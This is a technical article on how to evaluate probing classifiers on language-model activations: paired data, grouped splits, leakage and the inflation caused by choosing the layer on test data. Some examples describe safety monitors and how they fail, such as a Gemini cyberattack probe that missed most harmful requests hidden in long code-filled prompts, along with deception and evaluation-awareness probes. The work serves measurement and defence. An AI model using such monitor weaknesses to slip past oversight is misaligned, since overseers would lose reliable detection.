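# Held-out evaluation and data reuse in probing studies of neural network representations

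## What a probe measures and what its score is taken to show

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries at a given point in its computation. A researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers without changing the network. When the probe predicts the labels of new inputs well, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the labelled property, or that the probe could serve as a detector for it. Both conclusions depend on which data produced the score, and many studies use the same dataset both to pick the best-scoring probe and to report its score.

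A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for a given input. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and activations of several thousand numbers each. A fifty-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 activations, and a probe normally takes as input one of them or an average over the tokens at one layer.

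### History and present uses

Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the field, traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers of image-recognition networks and likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block they tabulated, rarely rising from one layer to the next. They published results for the whole series of layers, where many later studies report only the best layer's result. They thought validation error was more meaningful than training error but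 did not insist on using it, since their aim was to build intuition about a model.

Probe scores matter more now that probes are used in deployed systems. Google DeepMind runs probes in Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. Probes are attractive as monitors because they use activations the model already computes, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. Safety monitoring is a common production use of probes, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 as a possible first-stage filter against jailbreaks.

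Probes also serve as scientific evidence. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses them to support a claim about what models represent. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the experimenters inject one of nine sentences into a model's activations, use a probe to identify which one, and compare the result with the model's own answer. An inflated score can lead to missed attacks when a probe is used to detect them, and to a false belief about the model when a probe is used as evidence.

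### Two linear probes

Most probes in this literature are linear: they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression is the commoner of the two standard forms. Write $x$ for the activation, $w$ for the vector of weights and $b$ for a constant. The probe's estimate that the property is present is

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

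Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that give the true labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights. This penalty is called regularisation, and the researcher sets its strength $\lambda$. Regularisation matters because activation vectors have so many dimensions. With more dimensions than training examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training data perfectly, whatever the labels, so a perfect training score carries almost no information.

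The other form needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad \text{score}(x)=\theta^\top x.$$

Researchers call this a difference-of-means or mass-mean probe. It suits contrast pairs, which are prompts written to differ only in the property of interest, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever the two prompts in each pair share.

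Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a hypothetical case in which a model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, while the difference of means still follows the truth direction. The tilt may improve classification, though. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction optimised for classification can separate the classes better when their means are a poor guide to where they differ.

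### Accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a deception probe gives three deceptive replies scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three honest replies scores of 0.9, −0.2 and −1.1.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags all three deceptive replies but also wrongly flags the honest reply that scored 0.9, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83.

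AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positive replies at 2.1 and 1.4 rank above all three honest ones, and the positive reply at 0.3 ranks above two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance performance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

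Adding 2 to every score, as might happen if the new prompts were longer or had a different format, leaves the ranking and the AUROC of 0.89 unchanged. Accuracy at the old threshold drops to 0.5, because the probe now flags everything. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because the raw scores of a difference-of-means probe do not centre on zero as those of logistic regression do, so no single threshold is fair to both. But a working monitor still needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that one chosen earlier still works.

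### The layer is a hyperparameter

Researchers fit each probe's weights on training data, then use selection data, also called a validation set, to choose among the fitted probes. They use test data only to score the chosen probe.

Logistic regression finds the best $w$ and $b$ for the activations it is given, but the researcher has to choose which layer those activations come from. In practice, this means fitting one probe per layer and comparing the scores. The layer is therefore a hyperparameter, like the penalty strength $\lambda$, and choosing it requires separate data just as choosing $\lambda$ does.

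In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) split the 600 trials in each run into three sets of 200. They fitted a probe at every layer on the first set, chose the layer with the best accuracy on the second, refitted the probe at that layer on both sets together, and took every reported number from the third. They repeated this with three random seeds for each of 16 models, and the chosen layer changed from seed to seed on 10 of them. The layer that scores best on a couple of hundred examples often does so by chance.

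### The other choices, and how they multiply

The layer gets the most attention because studies so often sweep it, but a researcher settles several other things as well:

- **Token position:** the last token of the prompt, say, or a token in the model's reply.
- **Pooling:** how to get from many tokens to one score, for instance by averaging or by taking the maximum.
- **Probe type:** besides the two linear forms, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares attention probes, which learn how much weight each token deserves, probes on sparse features, and a cosine-similarity rule.
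- **Regularisation:** the form and strength of the penalty.
- **Training dataset:** which examples stand for the property.
- **Threshold:** the score above which the probe counts as having fired.

Some design choices change a probe's score considerably. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), logistic-regression probes for the sentiment of film reviews averaged 87.4% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B when applied to the prompt, and 75.4% when applied to the twentieth token of the model's output. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network changed average accuracy by less than two points at any position. No pooling method is best for every task either. Bajwa and Poesio got their best results for sycophancy from the last token, where the flattering and candid replies differ, and their best out-of-distribution results for high-stakes conversations from averaging over all tokens. For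 one of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a last-token probe performed near chance at all but the first few layers, so the study also used an average over tokens for that model.

What a probe learns depends on the choice of training dataset. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe trained on these might learn truth, or it might learn that the city and the country are closely associated, and it is impossible to tell which from these statements alone. Adding negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", separates the two possibilities, because the closely associated pairs then also appear in false statements.

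The options multiply. Take a modest search on a 32-layer model:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | every layer | 32 |
| Pooling | last token, mean, maximum | 3 |
| Probe type and regularisation | difference of means; logistic regression at four penalty strengths | 5 |
| Training dataset | two alternative sets of pairs | 2 |

That is 32 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 960 probes, before anyone has set a threshold or tried a second seed. Few studies report a search this large, but smaller ones are routine. For example, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) scored every combination of layer and pooling mode and named the one with the highest mean AUROC the best. The top score in any such search is partly due to luck, so choosing a layer on the evaluation data inflates the result.

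Some choices are not worth searching over. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, while switching from the simplest linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by 0.039.

### Three claims that one score has to carry

A single AUROC is often taken to show three different things: that the property can be read from the activations, that it can be read at this layer rather than another, and that the probe will detect it in real use. Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiment provides evidence on all three. They took 306 true facts and put each into a pair of conversations, identical except that the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start) described the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. They applied the probes only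 to the tokens of the shared fact. On held-out facts, three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000.

#### The property can be read from the activations

To show that a network's activations predict a property, a probe must be scored on test examples that were not used to fit it or to choose among probes. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, states the claim more fully as saying that a stated family of functions, trained on a stated dataset, can predict the property from the activations on held-out examples, and do so better than from a baseline representation. Held-out examples matter because a probe can fit its training data by memorising it. Of the 591 probes in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 165 generalised to test inputs and 426 had only memorised. Those probes were small neural networks, which memorise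 more readily than linear probes do.

Bajwa and Poesio's score of 1.000 supports a claim of this kind, although the probes may detect the persona in the system prompt rather than deception in general.

Decoding a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing, and Ravulapalli and colleagues demonstrate it. Their prompts paired eight names with eight obligations and then asked for the obligation of one name. On the trials that the models got wrong, a linear probe's accuracy in recovering the right obligation still exceeded the one-in-eight baseline by an average of 0.196 across 14 models (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). Showing that a model uses a property requires intervening on its activations, and testing the probe on more held-out data cannot replace that.

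#### It can be read at this layer rather than another

To show that a property resides at a particular layer, a study needs scores for all the layers on the same held-out examples, and a gap between layers that reappears on data not used to find it. A high score at the best layer doesn't support the claim if neighbouring layers score just as high. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 by five-fold cross-validation within the training data. Layers 11 to 20 all scored at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 tied at exactly 1.000, so their rule selected the earlier one. This is a good way to pick a layer, but such similar scores are very weak evidence that deception resides at layer 12.

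A more extreme case is the probe in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), which scored 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the study's causal evidence pointed to layer 5. Scores well below 1.000 can be just as unhelpful for identifying a layer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the AUROC for the smaller of two models peaked at 0.726 at layer 23, but its interval (0.708 to 0.745) overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. The layers may still differ, and a paired comparison on the same examples would be a more sensitive test. The larger model also peaked at layer 23, which is some support for the general region.

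#### The probe will detect the property in real use

To show that a probe will work in deployment, a study has to test it on prompts from real users, or on data that differs from the training pairs at least as much as those prompts do. Every choice, including the threshold, has to be fixed beforehand. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on two further datasets. AI Liar keeps the structure of the training pairs, with identical replies under different system prompts, and the best probe scored 0.992. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive replies differ in what they say, and the best probe scored 0.706. Model size may explain some of the shortfall, since Apollo Research had earlier reported 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model. The score of 1.000 on held-out facts did not predict the shortfall. Probes for evaluation awareness can be as uneven. One in *A Model Organism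 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scored 0.931 on one benchmark and had a median of 0.485 over four.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on the kinds of input a deployed monitor has to handle, setting thresholds on separate validation data. Their simplest probe, a linear one averaged over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short cyberattack requests. It missed 99.1% when the request was inside a very long prompt full of code, because averaging diluted the signal from a few harmful tokens among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. A probe that took the highest score over short windows of text missed 3.0% of these long prompts. The averaged probe raised false alarms on only 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so testing it on ordinary traffic alone would not have revealed the problem.

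## Building paired data and splitting it without leaks

Contrast pairs are hard to split into training and test data because the prompts in each pair are alike by design. Prompts that differ in one word are not independent examples, and a split that treats them as independent leaks information about the test set into training.

### Making the pairs

Take an invented example. A researcher wants a probe that detects whether a user is new to an activity, and writes 20 templates such as this one:

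*I have {never / often} tried {activity}. How long should I practise each day?*

The researcher fills each template's activity slot with each of 25 activities and writes each sentence twice, with "never" for label 1 and "often" for label 0. This gives 500 pairs, or 1,000 prompts, with 50 from each template. The researcher then runs the model on every prompt and stores each layer's activation at the final question mark. The 1,000 activations from each layer are the data for one probe.

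Both prompts in a pair end in the same question mark, so their activations at that token are identical before the first layer, and a probe on them must score 0.5. Any later success comes from information that the model has moved to the question mark from earlier words. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) removed the final full stop from pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", which made the answer word the last token. AUROC before the first layer then averaged 0.534 across six models. An ordinary linear probe beat a single direction computed from the pair differences by an average of 0.094 with the full stop, but only 0.016 without it. Removing the full stop would therefore have made truth seem to occupy one direction in every model, although that direction largely reflected which word came last.

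Bajwa and Poesio left the system prompt out of their deception probes' input for a similar reason. It contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe could get the label from that word. They also cut the last five words of each fact, so that the reply could still end truthfully or falsely.

Truncating long conversations can remove the text that distinguishes the two inputs in a pair. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used pairs of conversations that differ only in the final reply, and a person had preferred one of the two replies. A 384-token limit cut off the ends of long conversations and left 649 of 8,000 held-out pairs with identical inputs. Cutting from the start instead left 34 such pairs, whose texts were already identical before truncation.

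The flip also has to change the intended property. For *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, varying the sentence that gives the person's motive. Three volunteers judged the motive in each text, and 98% of their judgements matched the intended label.

### What pairing removes and what it leaves

As an idealisation, write the two activations of pair $i$ as a shared part $c_i$, which holds the topic and wording, plus or minus a part $d$ that depends on the label:

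$$x_i^+=c_i+d,\qquad x_i^-=c_i-d,\qquad x_i^+-x_i^-=2d.$$

The shared part therefore cancels in a difference-of-means probe. Logistic regression also benefits from the balance, even though it does not subtract one prompt from the other. Chess appears equally often under each label, so the topic alone does not help predict the label.

The more closely the two texts in a pair match, the more of their content cancels. Bajwa and Poesio used high-stakes pairs that match only loosely. For example, they paired a request for help designing a park with a request to assess whether a dam will fail. Most of the wording differs between these two requests, so it does not cancel.

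Anything else that always changes with the label is also part of $d$. In the invented example, "never" is a negative word, so the probe might detect negation rather than inexperience. The researcher can vary the wording of the contrast ("I am new to chess", "I am experienced at chess") and, in some templates, put the negative word in the statement of experience ("I have not missed a week of chess in years"). Bajwa and Poesio did something similar for sycophancy, where a sycophantic reply agrees with a false claim. They included replies that agree with a true claim, which made up 29% of the candid replies. A probe that had learned only to spot agreement would misclassify them.

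Vicidomini avoided making false statements by inserting "not" because models represent negation separately. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where its ranking of true and false statements was almost completely reversed.

Matching the two classes on one nuisance feature can leave others unmatched. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, asked how often a given letter occurs in a word. Word length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer. After they balanced length, predictors that saw only the word and the letter in question still reached 61%, because some letters tend to repeat and because a word with no repeated letters can only give a count of one. Controlling for those shortcuts too lowered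 accuracy to 40%. Prompt format can also reveal the label. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes came close to 100% accuracy when the format changed with the label.

Some designs deliberately add a difference between paired prompts and then subtract its average effect. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), each prompt appears once with a positive answer token at the end and once with a negative one. Subtracting each group's average activation removes the average effect of the token. The positive answer has to be right for some prompts and wrong for others, because if it were always right, the subtraction would also remove the property being probed.

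### When a split separates the members of a pair

Suppose the researcher shuffles the 1,000 prompts and puts 800 in the training set. About 80% of the test prompts then have their partner in the training set. If the test set contains "I have often tried chess", the training set usually contains a near copy with the opposite label. Activations have enough dimensions for the probe to fit the part $c_i$ that each training prompt shares with its partner, so the probe tends to give the test prompt its partner's label. That label is always wrong, so accuracy falls below chance.

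*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) encountered this problem with pairs in which a passage either agreed or conflicted with the known answer to a question. A random split gave an accuracy of 0.244 at layer 8, while keeping both versions of each question on the same side of the split gave 0.56.

Kirin found that splitting pairs between training and test data can either raise or lower a probe's score. A probe that judged each reply on its own scored 21.75% when 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set, and 54.9% when each pair was kept together. In the paper's first version, Kirin presented the below-chance score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but has since withdrawn that claim.

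The other probe took as input the difference $\Delta$ between the two replies' activations. Its dataset held two rows for each pair, $\Delta$ with one label and $-\Delta$ with the other. The probe had no constant term, so $w^\top(-\Delta)=-w^\top\Delta$, and fitting one row correctly guaranteed the right answer on the other. This probe scored 84.5% with the rows split at random and 61.5% with the pairs kept together. The corrected figures come from a larger rerun, so the leak may not account for the whole change.

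A grouped split prevents both errors by assigning whole pairs, rather than individual prompts, to training or test. Kirin recommends counting the pairs that appear in both sets; the count must be zero. A researcher can still reuse the test set, however. *CogBias* (2026) split its data by pair but had no separate validation set and reported test accuracy directly.

### Shared templates, topics, entities and words

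Even when pairs are kept together, the training and test sets still have a lot in common. If a dataset has several questions about one scientist, a probe can learn something about the scientist from the training questions and apply it to the test questions. The probe then usually scores well, but its score falls when all the questions about each scientist are on the same side of the split.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured this for hallucination detectors. A small neural network scored an AUROC of 0.681 on Mistral and 0.713 on Qwen, two open models, when all questions about a person were kept together, and 0.867 and 0.863 when the questions were split at random. A perturbation-based detector gained less than 0.03 from the random split on the same questions, so the increase depends heavily on the detection method. The random split also used a single test set instead of cross-validation,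 which may explain some of the difference.

A leak can also create an apparent finding about the model. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace when reasoning traces were split at random. With this split, the probe for a 4-billion-parameter model seemed to miss one category of failure more often than another (0.742 against 0.717). When all traces from the same problem were kept on one side of the split, the difference was −0.003 (interval −0.018 to 0.012).

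Datasets of single words can also leak between training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to sort a model's vocabulary into categories, and found that 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in training, such as the same word with a capital letter. Grouping the variants lowered median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) from 0.874 to 0.841 in Pythia-160M. One category fell to 0.500, which is chance, so its apparent success had come entirely from the variants.

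Overlap between training and test data also affected probes of earlier language models such as BERT. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for testing grammatical knowledge. In one, 98% of the test items also appeared in training, always with the same label; in another, 3% did. Removing these items usually hurt probes on randomly initialised networks more than probes on trained ones. On one task, accuracy fell by 25% for a randomly initialised BERT and by 12% for the trained version. The repeated items had inflated the random baseline's accuracy more than the trained model's, which made the trained model look less informative than it was.

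Sometimes grouping barely changes the results. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reran its evaluation with all variants of each base problem in the same fold, and AUROC changed by at most 0.003 for any of its five models. This rules out shared problems and templates as the explanation for a high score.

Recent studies group by different units, depending on how they generated their examples. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), for instance, groups by question. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) studies models that call software tools and groups by task.

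| Study | What stays on one side | Split |
|---|---|---|
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | the immediate and long-term versions of a question | 80/20 |
| Vicidomini | the true and false versions of a statement | five folds |
| Wu and Shi | all versions of an event | five folds |
| *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* | every step and condition of a task | five folds |
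| Acharya and colleagues | all prompts about the same word | three folds |

Even when the unit for splitting the data is chosen carefully, the training and test sets can still overlap. Acharya and colleagues point out that their models break words into smaller tokens, and that a test word's last token can also occur in training words. A probe for a word's last letter might therefore recognise the token without having learned anything general about spelling.

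When every template appears with every topic, holding out templates does not hold out topics. In the invented dataset, holding out 4 of the 20 templates leaves all 25 activities in training. To test on new templates and new activities at once, the researcher has to train on 16 templates with 20 activities (640 prompts), test on the other 4 templates with the other 5 activities (40 prompts), and discard the 320 prompts that mix the two. Because this discards almost a third of the data, it makes sense to decide first what the claim requires. A probe meant to handle new wording needs new templates in its test set, while new activities matter more if users will raise topics that are not on the list.

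### Near-duplicates

Researchers often use a language model to write prompts or replies, and its outputs can repeat. Two near-identical texts may have different pair numbers, so grouping by pair can still put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a data leak revealed by a control that scored too well. The control compared two models fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, so a probe should have separated them poorly, but its AUROC was close to 1.0. The dataset contained duplicate activation vectors, some identical to the last bit, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies in both the training and test folds. Grouping each cluster of near-duplicates into one fold removed the leak.

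In paired data, a duplicate prompt links whole pairs. If a prompt in pair 12 nearly repeats one in pair 77, all four prompts belong in the same group.

Neighbouring tokens in a long text can also act as near-duplicates. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes on sequences generated by processes with hidden states, to predict how likely each hidden state was at each token. A random split put test tokens between nearby training tokens that had almost the same answer. Testing on new sequences instead lowered the median $R^2$ (the share of variation that the probe explains) only from 0.986 to 0.976. But for one slowly changing process, $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to 0.74, and to 0.64 when the probe was trained on the first fifth of the text and tested on the rest.

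### Scaling and dimension reduction

Many pipelines standardise activations before training by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the researcher computes these statistics from all the data, the test examples influence the probe's input. The same happens if the researcher fits principal component analysis, which compresses activations into fewer directions, to data that includes the test set.

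This leak is hard to notice. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, each example shifts the mean by only a thousandth of its distance from the mean of the others. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) calls the leak minor, but still refits the scaling inside every fold of its nested cross-validation. Preprocessing that uses the labels is much riskier. If someone picks the 50 dimensions that best predict the label across the whole dataset, some will fit the test examples by chance and inflate the test score.

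The remedy is to make the grouped split first, then fit each preprocessing step on the training groups and apply it unchanged to the test groups. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also saves the scaling with each probe and reuses it on other datasets. Fitting preprocessing on training data alone does not fix a bad split, however. *When the Wrong Key Wins* did this in its random split, which still gave the higher scores.

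### Effective sample size and confidence intervals

Groups also determine how uncertain a score is. The 50 prompts from one template share most of their wording, so a probe tends to get them right or wrong together. Let $m$ be the number of prompts per template, $k$ the number of templates, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, and $\rho$ the correlation between two outcomes from the same template. One template's outcomes sum to a variance of $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. If the templates are independent, the variance of the overall accuracy is

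$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which is 1 for independent prompts. With 50 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, it is $1+49\times0.3=15.7$, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as $1{,}000/15.7\approx64$ independent ones.

For an accuracy of 0.85, treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.02. The design effect widens it to about ±0.09, which is larger than many reported differences between probes.

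Adding prompts to the same templates barely increases the effective size. Going from 50 to 200 prompts per template quadruples the dataset but raises the effective size only from 64 to 66, and it can't exceed $k/\rho$, or 67, however many prompts are added. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 100 templates raises the effective size to 270.

The correlation is seldom known in advance, so researchers usually estimate the interval with a cluster bootstrap. They draw 20 templates from the 20 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They take all the prompts from each template drawn, recompute the accuracy or AUROC, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling individual prompts instead would keep nearly every template in every draw, so the interval would reflect how the score varies over new prompts from the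 same 20 templates but leave out the larger uncertainty about how the probe performs on new templates.

If the pairs share no template or topic, the pair is the right unit to resample. Resampling whole pairs accounts for any correlation between a pair's two outcomes, including negative correlation. The correlation can be negative because a topic that raises both scores helps the probe on the positive prompt and hurts it on the negative one. If the pairs come from templates, resampling whole templates also keeps each pair together.

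Clustering makes little difference when groups are tiny. Yen had 67 positive examples from 63 entities. Resampling entities gave an AUROC interval of 0.866 to 0.939, and resampling examples gave 0.863 to 0.940.

Resampling by group makes a large difference when the probe is fitted to only a few groups. Wu and Shi applied their motive probes to 200 simulated survey respondents per condition and compared the probe's reading with the rating the model gave. They used a scale on which texts stating the motive average 1 and texts stating its opposite average 0. Resampling the respondents gave intervals of ±0.01 to ±0.02. But the probes were fitted to only 70 events, so Wu and Shi also resampled the events and refitted the probe each time. For one motive, the gap between rating and probe was 0.49, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.70. If refitting includes cross-validation, copies of an event drawn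 more than once have to stay in the same fold, or the bootstrap reintroduces the leak that the grouped split removed.

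## Why choosing the layer on the evaluation set inflates the score

If a researcher fits 32 probes, one per layer, scores them all on the test set and reports the highest score, the test labels help determine which probe is reported. The reported score is therefore too high on average. A grouped split does not prevent this, because it only keeps information about the test examples out of the probes' weights.

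The inflation comes from sampling error. On a test set of 100 prompts, each layer scores somewhat above or below what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The highest-scoring layer usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because sampling error raised its score on these particular prompts, so its score would tend to be lower on a new test set.

### The expected excess

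The measured score of layer $\ell$ is $\hat\theta_\ell=\theta_\ell+e_\ell$, where $\theta_\ell$ is the layer's true score and $e_\ell$ is its sampling error. If the researcher fixes the layer in advance, the error averages zero. If the researcher instead picks the best of $L$ layers that all have the same true score $\theta$, the measured score is $\theta+\max_\ell e_\ell$, and the maximum of several errors that each average zero is positive on average.

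If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ (the standard error of each score), the average excess is $s\,m(L)$, where $m(L)$ is the expected maximum of $L$ independent standard normal variables. The value of $m(L)$ is 0.56 for two layers, 1.63 for 12, 2.07 for 32 and 2.43 for 80.

Errors at different layers are not independent, because every layer is scored on the same prompts and a confusing prompt tends to hurt all of them. Radiologists face the same situation when they compare two imaging methods on the same patients. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses the correlation between the two AUROCs to reduce the standard error of their difference. Correlation shrinks the selection excess for the same reason. Suppose the errors of any two layers have correlation $r$. Each error then splits into a part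 $z_0$ that all layers share and a part $z_\ell$ of its own, all independent standard normals:

$$e_\ell=s\left(\sqrt{r}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-r}\,z_\ell\right).$$

The shared part raises or lowers every layer together, so choosing among layers cannot exploit it. Only the layers' own parts contribute to the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_\ell\hat\theta_\ell\bigr]-\theta=s\,\sqrt{1-r}\;m(L).$$

In a real network, errors tend to be more correlated between neighbouring layers than between distant ones, so no single $r$ fits every pair. If the errors are normal with equal variance, the excess lies between the formula's values for the smallest and largest correlations between any two layers.

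### Worked numbers for AUROC

The formula needs a standard error. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give one for AUROC with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_+n_-}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both depend on the score distributions. A common approximation, which is exact for exponential distributions, is $Q_1=\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2=2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated CT scans from 51 patients with disease and 58 without, which gave an AUROC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032.

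For a test set of 50 positives and 50 negatives with no signal, $\theta=0.5$, both $Q$ values are 1/3, and the standard error is 0.058. The best of 32 independent layers therefore averages $0.5+0.058\times2.07=0.62$. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the excess over 0.5 is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.1}=0.32$, which reduces it from 0.12 to 0.04, and the best layer averages 0.54. In both cases, the chance baseline for a best-layer score is above 0.5 and has to come from a permutation test.

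At a true AUROC of 0.8, $Q_1=0.667$ and $Q_2=0.711$, so

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{0.16+49\times0.0267+49\times0.0711}{2{,}500}}=\sqrt{\frac{4.95}{2{,}500}}\approx0.045.$$

The table gives the average excess for this case and others, with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

| True AUROC | Test examples | Standard error | 32 layers, $r=0$ | 32 layers, $r=0.9$ | 80 layers, $r=0$ | 80 layers, $r=0.9$ |
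|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.045 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

The normal approximation gets worse as the true score approaches 1, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. A layer with a true AUROC of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 from luck.

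The rows for 1,000 examples also assume that the examples are independent, but prompts from the same template are not. In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts from 20 templates carried about as much information as 64 independent ones. If the same were true for AUROC, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.8 would be 0.056 rather than 0.014. The excess from choosing the best of 32 layers with $r=0.9$ would then be 0.037 instead of 0.009, so choosing the layer on a large toy dataset can inflate the score as much as choosing it on a small one.

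### What makes the excess large or small

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent test examples, so halving the excess takes four times as many examples. The number of options matters less, because $m(L)$ grows slowly. For the search over 960 combinations of layer, pooling, probe type and training dataset described earlier, $m(L)$ is about 3.23, only 56% more than for 32 layers.

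A wide search can also lower the correlation between the options' errors, which may matter more than the number of options. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, but a probe on the last token and a probe on an average over tokens may fail on quite different prompts. With a true AUROC of 0.8 and 100 test examples, the best score among 960 equally good options exceeds the true value by about 0.045 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by about 0.10 if the correlation is 0.5.

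The formula assumes that all the options are equally good, which is the worst case. If one layer's true score exceeds the others by several times the standard error of the difference, that layer comes top on almost any test set, whether its own error is positive or negative. Its reported score is therefore nearly unbiased. According to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which covers models that predict the activity of chemical compounds, selection bias may also be negligible when a search compares only a few stable models.

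The gap between the best layer's measured score and the average across layers is a rough upper limit on the excess. If all the layers are equally good, their errors average zero, so the gap equals the excess on average. If some layers are better than others, part of the gap reflects that difference, and the excess is usually smaller than the gap.

For example, Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used probes at the last prompt token of 444 programming tasks to predict whether the code that a 4-billion-parameter model was about to write would pass its tests. Across the eight layers probed (29 to 36), cross-validated AUROC ranged from 0.873 to 0.878 and averaged 0.876. Reporting the best layer's score would have inflated the result by only about 0.002, the gap between the best score and the average. In a sweep that included early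 layers near chance, this gap would be much wider, and too loose a limit on the inflation to be useful.

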